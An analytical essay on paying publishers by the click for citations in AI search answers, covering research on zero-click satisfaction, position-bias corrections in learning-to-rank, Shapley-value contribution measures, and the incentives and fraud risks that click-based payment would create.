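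In a study by Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, sixty people used a phone to look up simple facts, such as a celebrity's hair colour. They clicked nothing after 576 of their 607 queries, but said they were satisfied with 194 of the 274 tasks (71%). The researchers had chosen tasks that a results page could answer, so this rate is higher than it would be in ordinary use. Judges also assessed a random sample of searches without clicks from a digital assistant's logs, and thought the user was satisfied in 45% of them.

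*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) collected people's reasons for abandoning a search at the moment they did so, and in one case out of five the reason had nothing to do with whether the results satisfied them.

The most recent measurement comes from Microsoft. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded.

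| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a click | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Queries without a click | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |

Microsoft deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these percentages don't describe searches in general. The data also cover search pages with all kinds of direct answers, not just AI answers. Still, queries without a click in this sample were about as likely to succeed as to fail. The judges could tell success from failure only because they saw what else the person did. Microsoft trained software to make the same distinction from scrolling, time on the page and later queries. Its balanced accuracy on queries without clicks was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

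### Answers that people used without clicking

Chilton and Teevan (2011), in *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, used more than 200 million Bing queries from one week in August 2010 to compare 15 kinds of ready-made answer that Bing placed above its ordinary results. They published click rates only relative to the average of the 15 kinds.

The horoscope answer was a list of links to the twelve signs, so people had to click to read a horoscope. They clicked on it 2.24 times as often as on the average answer. The dictionary answer gave the definition, and people clicked on it 0.31 times as often as average. The time-zone answer gave the local time and contained no links, so it could not get any clicks.

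People who saw the dictionary answer rarely clicked on the ordinary results either (0.30 times the average). But when the dictionary answer appeared in a session, it appeared 2.64 times on average, more than any other kind of answer. Evidently people were looking up one word after another and reading the definitions on the page. If Bing had paid its suppliers by the click, the horoscope site would have earned about seven times as much per appearance as the dictionary.

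This comparison is limited because people who look up words may click less than horoscope readers whatever Bing displays. Complete answers also did not always end the search. When Bing displayed a time or a simple fact, people clicked on the ordinary results about 30% more often than average. Some of them probably wanted something else, such as information about a film's sequel when Bing had supplied a date.

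### Satisfied, or just unsuspecting?

There is less evidence on why people don't click on the sources of AI answers. Pew's panelists ended their browsing sessions more often after pages with an AI Overview than after pages without one, perhaps because the Overview had answered their questions. But Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, which people also do when they give up.

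One result in the regression by Chapekis and colleagues doesn't fit well with the explanation that Overviews mostly ended sessions by answering questions. If that were so, the link between Overviews and ended sessions should be strongest for queries that begin with a question word, but it was weaker for them. By their estimates, an Overview went with about 18% higher odds of the session ending for those queries, compared with about 60% for other queries. Perhaps Google already answered many questions on the results page without an Overview, so there was less left to change, but the regression can't establish whether that is the reason.

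A click is ambiguous too. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that a long visit to a web page may mean that the AI overview left out what the reader needed, or that it made the reader curious to learn more. They tested this on logs from a commercial search engine that had asked its users to rate each overview out of five. A simple rule based on clicks and follow-up queries had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, and so accounted for about 3% of their variance. Their own method, in which a language model interprets each action in light of the query and the overview, reached 0.46, which is still far from reliable.

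Readers may be satisfied with a bad answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but the students were mostly satisfied without opening the references. This was true even for systems such as Qwen, whose references had scored poorly for accuracy. The result is preliminary because the sample was so small, but it means that a missing click doesn't prove either that the sources supplied something good or that they supplied nothing.

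Clicks also depend on how much effort it takes to reach the evidence. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers open up the evidence behind a citation in small steps, without leaving the answer. In a lab study, people used every step and wrote substantially better revisions of the AI's claims. Readers may therefore want evidence that they would not go to another website to find. Under click-based payment, a source consulted this way would earn nothing unless the company counted each step as a click.

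### What the answer leaves unsaid

Clicks are a noisy sign of contribution, but the more serious objection is that a source that contributed more can get fewer clicks. Someone who has read an AI answer opens a source mainly to find what the answer left out or to check something in it that they doubt, and neither reason reflects what the source contributed to the answer.

In the ferry strike example, paying by the click would earn the local paper more from an answer that used less of its work. If the AI lists all 14 cancelled sailings from the paper's article, most travellers have no reason to open it. An answer that cites the same article but says only that "several sailings" are off uses almost none of the paper's work, yet anyone with a ticket has to click to find out whether their sailing is cancelled.

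The best experimental support comes from the Newscron app, where longer extracts from the same articles brought fewer clicks. An extract isn't an AI answer, but the comparison is the right one for this argument because only the amount of each article shown to readers changed.

The argument is weaker when we compare different sources. Suppose an answer passes on nine details from each of two pages. One page has ten details that a reader would want and the other has fifty, so the first has one left and the second has 41. A third page has only one such detail, which the answer repeats. It contributed least and will probably get the fewest clicks. Pages with more details may both supply more to answers and leave more to read, in which case clicks and contribution would rise together.

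Clicks may therefore be a tolerable guide if sources differ mainly in how much useful material they have. If they differ mainly in how much of that material the answer already gives the reader, clicks will favour sources that the AI summarised badly or only mentioned. No one seems to have measured which difference is larger for AI answers.

A reader who doubts a surprising medical claim may open the citation to check it, especially if the source is unfamiliar. If the source is a hospital, the reader may accept the claim without clicking, and the hospital would then lose money because people trust it. But readers also tend to open sites whose names they know, and it's unclear which effect is stronger.

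### Doesn't a click at least show interest?

Someone who clicks on a page has chosen it over the others and spent a little effort on it. In Hwang and colleagues' sample, more than nine in ten queries with a click succeeded. If payments are meant to reward the sources that people want to read, a click is reasonable evidence.

A click reflects a reader's interest in a page, but the AI company is paying for material used in the answer. The two can differ even within one article. A reader might learn the dates of a strike from an answer that took them from a news agency, then open a newspaper's report for its photographs. Readers also decide whether to click before seeing the page, based on a title or a publisher's name, and may find nothing of interest there.

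Clicks also come from only a small minority of readers. A reader who doesn't click because the answer settled their question has no effect on how the company divides the money.

In one Microsoft experiment that Hwang and colleagues describe, a new ranking model raised the click measures while their software detected less good abandonment. In another, a click measure got worse while good abandonment improved. Someone looking only at clicks would have adopted the first change and rejected the second, but Microsoft did neither at once and investigated both further. If Microsoft had been paying sources a fixed price per click, the first change might have raised its payments while fewer people found what they needed on the results page.

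### Were the missing clicks a loss to readers?

Agarwal and Sen found that people were equally satisfied with Google whether or not it displayed Overviews. If people had clicked less mainly because Overviews made them give up in frustration, those who saw Overviews should have been less satisfied. The finding therefore makes it more likely that the answers replaced visits that readers did not much miss.

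But the result is also evidence against the claim that each missing click means the answer served the reader better. Without Overviews, people apparently got what they needed from the pages themselves. However, *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail* (2012), an older study with 361 participants, found that short written answers on the results page raised people's ratings of search quality and helped them finish without clicking. Those answers covered unusual queries, for which ordinary results may have been worse.

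If Overviews do little for readers, Google may owe its sources little in total, but that doesn't affect how it should divide the money among them. The local paper still supplied the news of the cancelled sailings, even if travellers would have been just as happy to read it on the paper's website.

### Putting a number on contribution

To show that clicks misjudge contribution, we need a measure of contribution that doesn't involve clicks. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. To calculate it, we start with no sources, bring them in one at a time, and record how much value each one adds to what is already there. We repeat this for every possible order, and a source's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it added.

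Let v(S) be the value of an answer written from a set of sources S. The Shapley value of source i is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all orderings of the sources, where S is the set of sources that come before i.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four conditions that make this rule attractive:

- The shares add up to the value of the whole answer.
- Two sources that are always interchangeable get the same share.
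- A source that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the value of an answer is the sum of separate parts, such as facts, one can work out the shares for each part and add them.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four.

Consider an answer that contains three facts of equal weight. Sources A and B each supply fact 1. Source C alone supplies facts 2 and 3. There are six possible orders:

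| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

A gets credit for fact 1 in the three orders where it comes before B, and B gets it in the other three. C adds its two facts in all six orders. Mobius and colleagues prove that whenever value is the share of facts covered, the Shapley value splits the credit for each fact equally among the sources that carry it, so we can calculate it without listing the orders.

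Patel and colleagues reject dividing money by removing each source in turn and seeing what the answer loses, for two reasons. The first is that sources that share a fact can get no credit for it. If A is removed, B still has fact 1, and if B is removed, A still has it, so this test would give both of them nothing, although the answer would lose the fact if both were removed. The second is that the shares need not add up to the total.

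Now suppose the AI company has $100 to divide and displays the links in the order A, B, C. Readers click purely by position, with 60 clicks on the first link, 30 on the second and 10 on the third. Then suppose the company reverses the order.

| Source | Paid by contribution | Paid by clicks, links in order A, B, C | Paid by clicks, links in order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $16.67 | $60 | $10 |
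| B | $16.67 | $30 | $30 |
| C | $66.67 | $10 | $60 |

C supplies two-thirds of the answer but receives a tenth of the money in the first order. Reversing the links moves $50 from A to C, although the answer and its sources haven't changed. C's $60 is now roughly in line with its contribution, but only by luck, and B earns three times as much as A for supplying the same fact.

The click numbers assumed here are extreme. People in the search experiments considered what a link offered as well as its position, so the real payments would probably be less lopsided. But even with the effect of position removed, clicks would measure which pages people wanted to open, and that need not match the contributions of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the answer states facts 2 and 3 in full, readers may have no more reason to open C than A or B.

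The contribution figures also depend on how much weight each fact gets. I could weight the facts equally only because I invented the example. In a real answer, somebody must decide whether a casualty figure is worth more than a date.

 

The result also depends on which other sources count. Suppose that a fourth source, D, also has facts 2 and 3, but the search engine did not retrieve it. If the calculation includes D, C's share falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In the prototype that Mobius and colleagues tested on news about a war, 86% of the cited facts and comments came from only one publisher among the articles retrieved for the query. Across their whole collection of articles, only 27% did, so a publisher that seems to be the only source of a fact in one answer may be one of many that reported it.

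The Shapley value also doesn't measure what readers cared about. If nearly everyone who asked the question wanted fact 1, equal weights undervalue A and B. Clicks might help correct this because they carry some information about what people want, but they would again miss readers whom the answer satisfied.

### When there are hardly any clicks to count

The example also assumed 100 clicks, but real answers seldom produce that many. In OpenAI's confidential report, most of the publisher's pages had click rates of around 0.1%. At that rate, a source that appears in 1,000 answers would get one click on average. The chance that it gets none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. It has about the same chance of getting exactly one click, and about a 26% chance of getting two or more.

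Two sources with identical prospects would therefore get the same number of clicks only about 31% of the time. The rest of the time, one would earn more by luck. If the three-source answer drew a single click in a month, the whole $100 would go to A with a probability of 60%, to B with 30% or to C with 10%, and the other two sources would get nothing. The payments would average $60, $30 and $10 only over many such months.

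Luck matters less as clicks accumulate. The typical error is about 10% for a source that expects 100 clicks and 1% for one that expects 10,000. At a click rate of 0.1%, though, 100 clicks require 100,000 answers. A national newspaper could reach that number quickly, while a hobby site might need years. The hobby site wouldn't be underpaid on average, since a lucky month makes up for several empty ones, but it couldn't plan around its income.

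Collecting more data would not fix the mismatch between clicks and contribution. After a million answers with the links in the order A, B, C, the company could measure A's 60% share of the clicks very precisely, but A would still have supplied a sixth of the answer.

### No direct comparison yet

No published study seems to compare clicks on the sources of real AI answers with a measure of what each source contributed. Patel and colleagues checked their method against people's judgements of which documents were relevant. Mobius and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the money but did not include clicks.

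Their sample of 1,974 answered queries from a single hour was too small for such a comparison anyway. At Pew's click rate of 1%, those queries would have produced about 20 clicks, so click-based payment could have reached at most about 20 of the 1,103 publishers that carried something the answers cited.

An AI company could run the study with its own records. It would need perhaps millions of answers, with the links shuffled at random, and a contribution score for each source. If sources with high scores also attracted most of the clicks, the objection to click-based payment would be much weaker, and a company could pay by the click without calculating contribution. If the argument about what answers leave unsaid is right, clicks on the same source should fall when the answer passes on more of its material.

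## Can click counts be corrected for placement?

A defender of click-based payment can accept that placement affects clicks and propose correcting for it. If a link in third place gets a sixth of the clicks it would get in first place, the company can count each of those clicks six times. Search engineers have studied such corrections since at least 2008. Clicks are an easy way to train ranking software on what people want, but the training goes wrong if clicks that come from a good position are treated as evidence of a good page.

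### Dividing out the position

Most corrections start from the position-based model, in which the chance of a click is the product of two numbers:

chance of a click = chance that a reader looks at the position × chance that a reader who sees the link clicks on it

The chance that a reader looks at a position depends only on the position, and the link's appeal, the chance that a reader who sees the link clicks on it, depends only on the link. Suppose 60% of readers look at a position, and 5% of those who see a certain link there click on it. The link's click-through rate is then 3% of the times it appears. Dividing 3% by 60% recovers the link's appeal, 5%, and the same calculation works in any other position.

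In the three-source example, readers clicked A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times when the links appeared in that order. Suppose they look at the three positions in the ratio 6:3:1.

| Source | Clicks | Relative chance that readers look | Corrected score | Share of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 10 | $33.33 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 10 | $33.33 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 | $33.33 |

If the company reverses the order of the links, C gets 60 clicks and A gets 10, but the corrected scores are still equal, so the payments don't change. Without the correction, reversing the links moved $50 from A to C.

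### Measuring how often readers look

A company usually can't see where readers look, but it can estimate how often they look at each position by moving links around. Suppose a link gets 60 clicks in first place and 10 from the same number of readers after the company moves it to third. The link's appeal hasn't changed, so under the position-based model, readers look at third place a sixth as often as first. The company can divide a pool of money using these ratios, without knowing the actual rates, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

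Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proved in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) that weighting each click by the inverse of the viewing probability removes the bias. Let v be the chance that a reader looks at a link, and let a be its appeal, the chance that a reader who looks at it clicks. Each appearance produces a click with probability v × a, and each click counts as 1/v, so the average credit per appearance is v × a × 1/v = a. This works only if every link has some chance of being seen and the company knows v.

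They also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week, their software swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. By their estimates, the least viewed of these positions got about 12% as much attention as the first. They then trained two versions of the ranking software on about 7,200 clicks, one with the correction and one without, and mixed the two versions' results to see which version's results people clicked more. The corrected version got more clicks on 95 queries, fewer on 60 and the same number on 102, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they also judged the versions by clicks, so the test can't show that the clicked articles were more useful.

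### Readers who stop on the way down

The position-based model leaves out the other links on the page. The cascade model accounts for them by assuming that readers go down the list and stop at the first result that satisfies them. For *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) changed the order of results on a major search engine and compared four explanations of the clicks. A simple decline in attention from one position to the next fitted the data poorly. The cascade model fitted best, at least for results near the top.

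If readers behave this way, a link's chance of being seen depends on what is above it. Suppose a source is in second place. If the first link satisfies 90% of readers, only 10% reach the second, but if the first satisfies 20%, 80% do. Using a single weight for second place would underpay the source in the first case, where it appears below a good competitor, and overpay it in the second.

The choice of model can also change the payments substantially. Suppose the 100 clicks in the example came from 10,000 answers, in line with Pew's rate of 1%. In the plain cascade model, everyone who hasn't clicked moves on to the next link. That means 10,000 readers saw A, 9,940 saw B and 9,910 saw C, so placement hardly mattered. Dividing each source's clicks by the number of readers who saw it gives A $59.84, B $30.10 and C $10.06, almost what they would get without a correction. Under the position-based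 model, each source got $33.33 for the same clicks.

The plain cascade model is implausible for AI answers because it assumes that nobody gives up before the end of the list, whereas most readers of an answer probably never look through the links. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) notes that the model also can't explain more than one click on a page, and describes several more flexible versions. Some let readers carry on after a click. Others add a chance that readers give up, which the company then has to estimate too.

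### Trusting the order

In the position-based model, a link is equally appealing wherever readers see it. The eye-tracking studies gave some reason to doubt this, since people may take a high position as a sign of quality. Researchers call the resulting extra clicks trust bias.

Inverse weighting would still work if trust multiplied every link's clicks by the same amount, because the swap experiment would measure trust and attention together. It fails if trust helps poor links more than good ones. In this invented example, 1,000 readers look at both positions:

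| | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Useful link | 90 | 80 |
| Useless link | 40 | 10 |

The useful link loses a ninth of its clicks when it moves from first place to second, and the useless one loses three-quarters, so no single weight for second place can correct both counts.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes an affine correction. From a link's clicks, the company subtracts the clicks that a useless link would get in the same position, then divides by the difference in clicks between a useful link and a useless one there. In first place, the useful link scores (90 − 40) / 50 = 1 and the useless link scores (40 − 40) / 50 = 0. In second place, they score (80 − 10) / 70 = 1 and (10 − 10) / 70 = 0, so each link gets the same score in both positions.

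Some evidence supports this extra step. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) cites research on email and cloud file searches in which a model with trust bias explained clicks better than one with position bias alone. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) examines carousels, the rows of films or products that users swipe through on services like Netflix, and reports that position affected clicks even among items that people had looked at.

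But the affine correction is harder to use for payments. The company has to know how many clicks a useless link would attract in each position, and *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the scores remain biased if these numbers are wrong. The subtraction can also give a negative score to a weak source that happens to get no clicks one month, which would mean that the source owed the company money. Setting negative scores to zero would avoid this but would overpay weak sources on average, because their months with unusually many clicks would still count in full.

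### Results from Baidu

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks, where they know the right answer because they programmed how the readers behave. A much harder test became possible when the Chinese search company Baidu released records of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with expert ratings of how relevant 397,572 pages were to particular queries.

The team that released the data tried four well-known corrections and found that, overall, none did significantly better than using the raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected a problem with those experiments, partly because putting the pages in random order scored higher than any of the methods. They started again after cleaning the data, including removing placeholder entries, which made up about a fifth of the documents.

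The table gives some of their results for language models trained from scratch to rank pages. The score is higher when pages the experts rated highly are near the top. A random order scores about 6.7.

| What the model learned from | Raw clicks | Clicks with inverse weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each page separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| The whole list of pages | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Inverse weighting made both models worse. Another correction, which estimates position bias and relevance together, raised the first model's score from 7.25 to 7.46. In smaller models that used ready-made descriptions of the pages, corrections made little difference. An old formula that uses no clicks and mostly matches words in the query to words on the page beat every model trained on clicks.

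Position bias was present, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results. Correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks but did not bring the rankings closer to the experts' ratings.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The experts may have valued different things from the searchers. The test also included many pages that users would never have seen, because the experts rated pages from the top 1,000 candidates while the clicks came only from the top ten. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training data.

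Some of these problems wouldn't affect payments, because a payment scheme only weights clicks that people have already made and doesn't have to predict how relevant an unfamiliar page is. The Baidu results are therefore weak evidence against correcting click counts for position, but better evidence that corrected clicks can still differ from a careful judgement of the pages.

Research since then has made the corrections faster and more flexible. Hager and colleagues used the software described in *CLAX* to train click models on the full Baidu dataset in under two hours on a single graphics processor, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Cascade-type models ranked pages well, and a mixture of several models did better than any one of them alone, perhaps because different people browse in different ways. But the models that predicted clicks best still did not reliably rank pages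 best.

Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, first predict where a page should rank, then use the unexplained part of its actual rank to separate placement from appeal. This method doesn't require estimating viewing probabilities. They report better results than earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data.

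*RewardRank* (2025) reports a score of 8.42 on real Baidu clicks, against 8.23 for the best uncorrected method it lists and 7.88 for the better of two versions of inverse weighting. In that test, the software learned from whether people clicked anything on a results page. This may be a good way to rank pages, but it doesn't offer an obvious way to divide money among the links.

### The same clicks, different explanations

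Suppose A always appears first, B second and C third. The 60, 30 and 10 clicks could mean that the sources are equally appealing and readers look at the positions in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. They could also mean that readers look at all three positions and find A six times as appealing as C. More clicks wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same proportions.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out what a company would need to tell these explanations apart. One way is to have some pages appear in more than one position. If one page has appeared in first and second place and another in second and third, the company can compare all three positions, even though neither page has appeared in all three. The company can also compare similar pages in different positions, but it then needs a reliable way to tell which pages are similar.

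They also found that if the model of readers' behaviour is wrong, a ranking system that consistently puts the same pages in the same positions can make the errors worse. A company that is good at putting its best sources first may therefore find it hardest to measure how much their position increased their clicks.

Eye tracking confirms that a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about where people look. In *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro (2026) used recordings of 87 people choosing films on a page like Netflix's. They fitted the same position-based model from four starting guesses. It predicted clicks equally well each time, scoring −0.2304 on a scale where zero is perfect. When they also scored it on where people had looked, the results ranged from −0.74 to −0.90. The data included only 2,387 clicks,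 but the finding is worrying for payments because a company with click records alone would have no reason to prefer one version to another.

It could at least find out how uncertain its estimates are. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) estimate a range of plausible values, rather than a single number, for each viewing probability and each link's appeal. In simulations, their ranges for the viewing probabilities centred on the true values, while the standard method underestimated them for the first three positions. They treat the width of each range as a useful but approximate measure of uncertainty.

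AI answers complicate the swap experiment. Their sources may change places often without anyone shuffling them, but the text tends to change too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* cites a study in which AI Overviews appeared inconsistently for 33% of queries. If a source is first in one version of an answer and third in another, the version that lists it third may also reveal more of what it contains. The company couldn't tell whether the source lost clicks because of its position or because of the text. To measure the effect of position alone, it would have to keep the text fixed and shuffle only the links, which is easier when they are in a side panel than when they are in the text.

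The experiment would also need a lot of answers. Measuring a click-through rate to within about 5% takes around 400 clicks. At roughly Pew's rate of one click for every 300 links shown, links would have to appear 120,000 times in each position. Google could collect this data quickly, but a small AI company might struggle, especially if it had to repeat the experiment whenever it changed the layout.

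### Hidden links

Weighting clicks can't correct for a link that readers never had a chance to see, because the link gets no clicks and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. A company could sometimes fix this by moving the link out from behind a button for randomly chosen readers. But a page that the model used without citing has no link to move, so clicks can't measure what it contributed.

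Corrected scores are also less reliable for links that readers rarely see. Suppose two links each appear 1,000 times, and 10% of the readers who see a link click on it. Everyone sees the first link, so it gets about 100 clicks. Only 1% of readers see the second, so it gets one click on average, and the company counts each of its clicks 100 times to correct for this. Both links have an average score of 100, but the second link's score depends heavily on luck, since no clicks would give it zero and two would give it 200.

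Engineers often limit the weights to avoid such swings. In the Baidu study, for example, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues treated any viewing probability below 10% as 10%. The same limit would make the second link's payments steadier but cut its average score from 100 to 10. Joachims and colleagues found that when ranking software learns from clicks, overestimating small viewing probabilities is safer than underestimating them, but an overestimate would also pay the publisher of a rarely seen link less.

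A correction that is accurate on average can still be unfair to some sources if readers differ. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that existing corrections implicitly assume an "average" user. Suppose half of all readers use a computer and see a certain link, while the other half use a phone and don't. To correct for this, the company would count each click twice. But if 90% of one source's audience is on phones, only 10% of its readers see the link, and each click should count ten times. The source would get a fifth of what it is due. Separate weights for phones and computers would fix the error in this example, but differences in personal habits are harder to measure.

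### Appeal is not contribution

Even if the company solved all these problems and knew exactly how often readers look at each link, the corrected payments in the three-source example would still be $33.33 each. C supplied two-thirds of the answer, so payment by contribution would give it $66.67, and A and B $16.67 each. The corrected payments therefore give C half of what it would receive for its contribution, and A and B twice what they would receive for theirs.

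The correction even makes C's payment less accurate when the links appear in the order C, B, A. C earns $60 from uncorrected clicks because its link happens to come first, and the correction reduces that by $26.67.

An accurate correction recovers a link's appeal, which is how likely readers are to click it once they have seen it. For a company that wants to pay for reader interest, appeal is a better measure than raw clicks. But the correction accounts only for readers who didn't see the link. It still counts readers as uninterested if they saw the link but didn't need it because the answer had already given them the source's facts.

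One could try to correct for these readers too, by treating the answer as the first item in a cascade. If 5% of readers go on to the links after one answer and 20% after another, a click in the first answer would count four times as much. Sources would then lose less money when an answer settled the question. But the company would have to know why people stopped reading, and those who carried on might want different things from those who were satisfied. The extra weight would also be the same for every source in an answer, so C would still get $33.33 in the example.

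## What speaks for paying by the click, and what would it encourage?

A company might still reasonably pay sources by the click, because clicks are much easier to check than contribution, and because readers, not the company, decide which sources get them.

### A count that both sides can keep

When a reader clicks a link, the AI company can log the click and the publisher's server logs a request for the page, so the publisher can check the company's count. The two totals will rarely match exactly, since some readers close a page before it loads. But if the company reports 400 clicks in a month and the publisher counted 900 visits from the same links, the publisher has good grounds to complain.

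Publishers can't check payments for contribution in this way. Rijo notes that AI companies that share revenue use their own measure of each publisher's contribution to divide it. Abu-Fadel reports that publishers in Google's pilot find their earnings hard to follow from month to month. A publisher whose payment halves can't tell whether its articles became less useful or Google changed the formula.

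Clicks are easy to check only if the company provides the right data. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced figures on how often a site's pages appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode. But Search Engine World's *Sorta Google Finally Gives Publishers Something they call “AI Search Report”* complains that the reports leave out clicks. A publisher can count its visitors from Google, but it can't tell from these reports how many clicked a citation and how many clicked an ordinary result. Google could solve this by adding a label to the web address in each citation, which would show up in the publisher's logs.

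Counting clicks also costs a company almost nothing. To measure contribution, it has to run software, often another language model, over the answer and its sources, and somebody has to decide how much each fact is worth. Paying by the click leaves that choice to readers, although only about one visit in a hundred produces a click.

Advertisers have long paid by the click, but Google decided that AdSense, its service that pays websites for carrying adverts, would pay by the impression instead. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AdSense unveils major changes to how it pays publishers*, Google wanted to make fees easier to compare and expected websites' earnings to stay about the same, so the change is weak evidence against paying by the click.

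### What a visit is worth

Agarwal and Sen argue that a visit is worth more to a publisher than the advertising revenue from one page. Some visitors subscribe, and others remember the site and come back. The publisher also learns what its audience likes. A licence fee might replace the lost advertising revenue but not these benefits, and it could leave publishers financially dependent on Google.

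Suppose each visit earns a website two cents from advertising, and one visit in 1,000 leads to a $100 subscription. Subscriptions then add an average of ten cents per visit. A fee that replaced only the advertising would cover a sixth of what the visit was worth.

But this argument supports sending readers to publishers, not paying by the click. A publisher that receives a visit already gets advertising income and the chance of a subscription. Paying by the click adds a fee, while a publisher whose article satisfied the reader inside the answer gets neither the visit nor the fee. If the fee is meant to make up for missing visits, it goes to the wrong publishers.

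Agarwal and Sen recommend more prominent links and experiments with page designs that still give readers a realistic way to reach the original article. They think paying for each citation could help in the meantime but would not be enough, because it doesn't bring publishers any readers.

A standard price per click would have a practical advantage over licences for small publishers, which, as Agarwal and Sen point out, lack the bargaining power to negotiate good deals. A hobby site could accept a published rate without negotiating, although it would still earn very little from a handful of clicks.

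### The company that pays also designs the page

If an AI company pays publishers a fixed price per click, every visit to a publisher costs it money. The company could pay less while using just as much of the publishers' work, by writing fuller answers or putting the links where fewer people will open them.

There is good evidence that such changes would reduce clicks. In He and Liu's experiment, people clicked 17 times per 100 citations with one layout and 5 times with another. At ten cents a click, switching from the first to the second would cut the cost of 100 citations from $1.70 to 50 cents. In the Newscron experiment, revealing more of an article also reduced clicks.

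No large company pays the sources of its AI answers by clicks alone, so it is only a prediction that one would make links less prominent to save money. Google has recently made the links in its AI Overviews more prominent. But if it had to pay for each click, it would have less reason to do so, and publishers that wanted both visits and a fee could end up with fewer visits.

Dividing a fixed pool avoids this problem. Perplexity promised publishers 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, so it can't reduce the total it pays them by hiding links. It can still affect who gets the money by choosing which links people see first. An AI company that owned a publisher, or had a cheaper deal with one, might be tempted to favour it. Agarwal and Sen raise a related concern about Google favouring its own products, though they say their experiment does not show that Google broke competition law.

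### Popular articles and missing facts

Publishers would also have reason to change what they produce. The best evidence on this comes from an online news firm in Kenya, where Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström (2019), in *Media and motivation*, randomly assigned writers to earn either a fixed amount per article or an amount that depended on page views. With pay per view, page views rose by 180% per article and by 120% in total, while writers submitted about 40% fewer articles. (These figures don't multiply out exactly, since 2.8 times the views on 60% as many articles would be a rise of 68%. The researchers presumably estimated each effect separately.)

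So writers respond strongly when their pay depends on clicks. More popular articles aren't necessarily worse, and some of the articles that disappeared may have been of little use to anyone. But an AI answer might depend on a council budget report that few people would choose to open. The experiment is also an imperfect guide to how publishers would respond, because their income from AI companies may be too small to change what they commission. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, says that the effects of paying for engagement are still poorly understood.

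Publishers might also withhold the most useful fact. The local paper in the ferry example could let AI crawlers see how many sailings are cancelled but not which ones, so that anyone with a ticket would have to visit its site. Under click-based payment, the paper would earn more this way even though it contributed less to the answer. If the company paid for the facts it used, the paper would have a reason to share the full list.

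Withholding the list works only if nobody else has it. If a rival publishes it, the AI can use and cite the rival's article instead. In the war coverage that Mobius and colleagues collected, most of the cited facts and comments appeared in more than one publication, so withholding one would often have achieved little. The publishers best able to profit by withholding are therefore those whose reporting is hardest to replace. I know of no study that has found publishers doing this in response to click-based payment.

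Publishers could try to exploit payments for contribution too. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers that rewrite their pages to get more credit in AI answers, much as websites have long done to rank higher in search. In another theoretical model, from *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), creators choose how much to invest in quality and whether to share their work with a platform's AI. The platform gives part of its AI revenue to those who share, and under some conditions every creator shares. Click-based payment gives creators a weaker reason to share, because the AI can use their work without sending them a click.

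### False clicks

Someone could also click on a publisher's links just to raise its payments. There seems to be no published evidence of this happening with citations in AI answers, but click rates are low, so a few false clicks could easily bring a large gain.

At Pew's rate, 10,000 searches with an Overview produce about 100 clicks on citations. If one publisher receives five of these and then arranges 20 fake clicks, its share of the pool rises from 5% to 21% (25 of 120). If the company divided the money by how often each source appeared, the publisher would need thousands of extra searches to gain as much.

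Correcting for placement could make false clicks a bigger problem. If the company counts each click on the third link six times, one false click there counts as much as six on the first link.

How much reason the company has to look for fraud depends on how it pays. If it pays a fixed price per click, it loses money to false clicks. If it divides a fixed pool among publishers, the other publishers lose that money, and the company might not look as hard.

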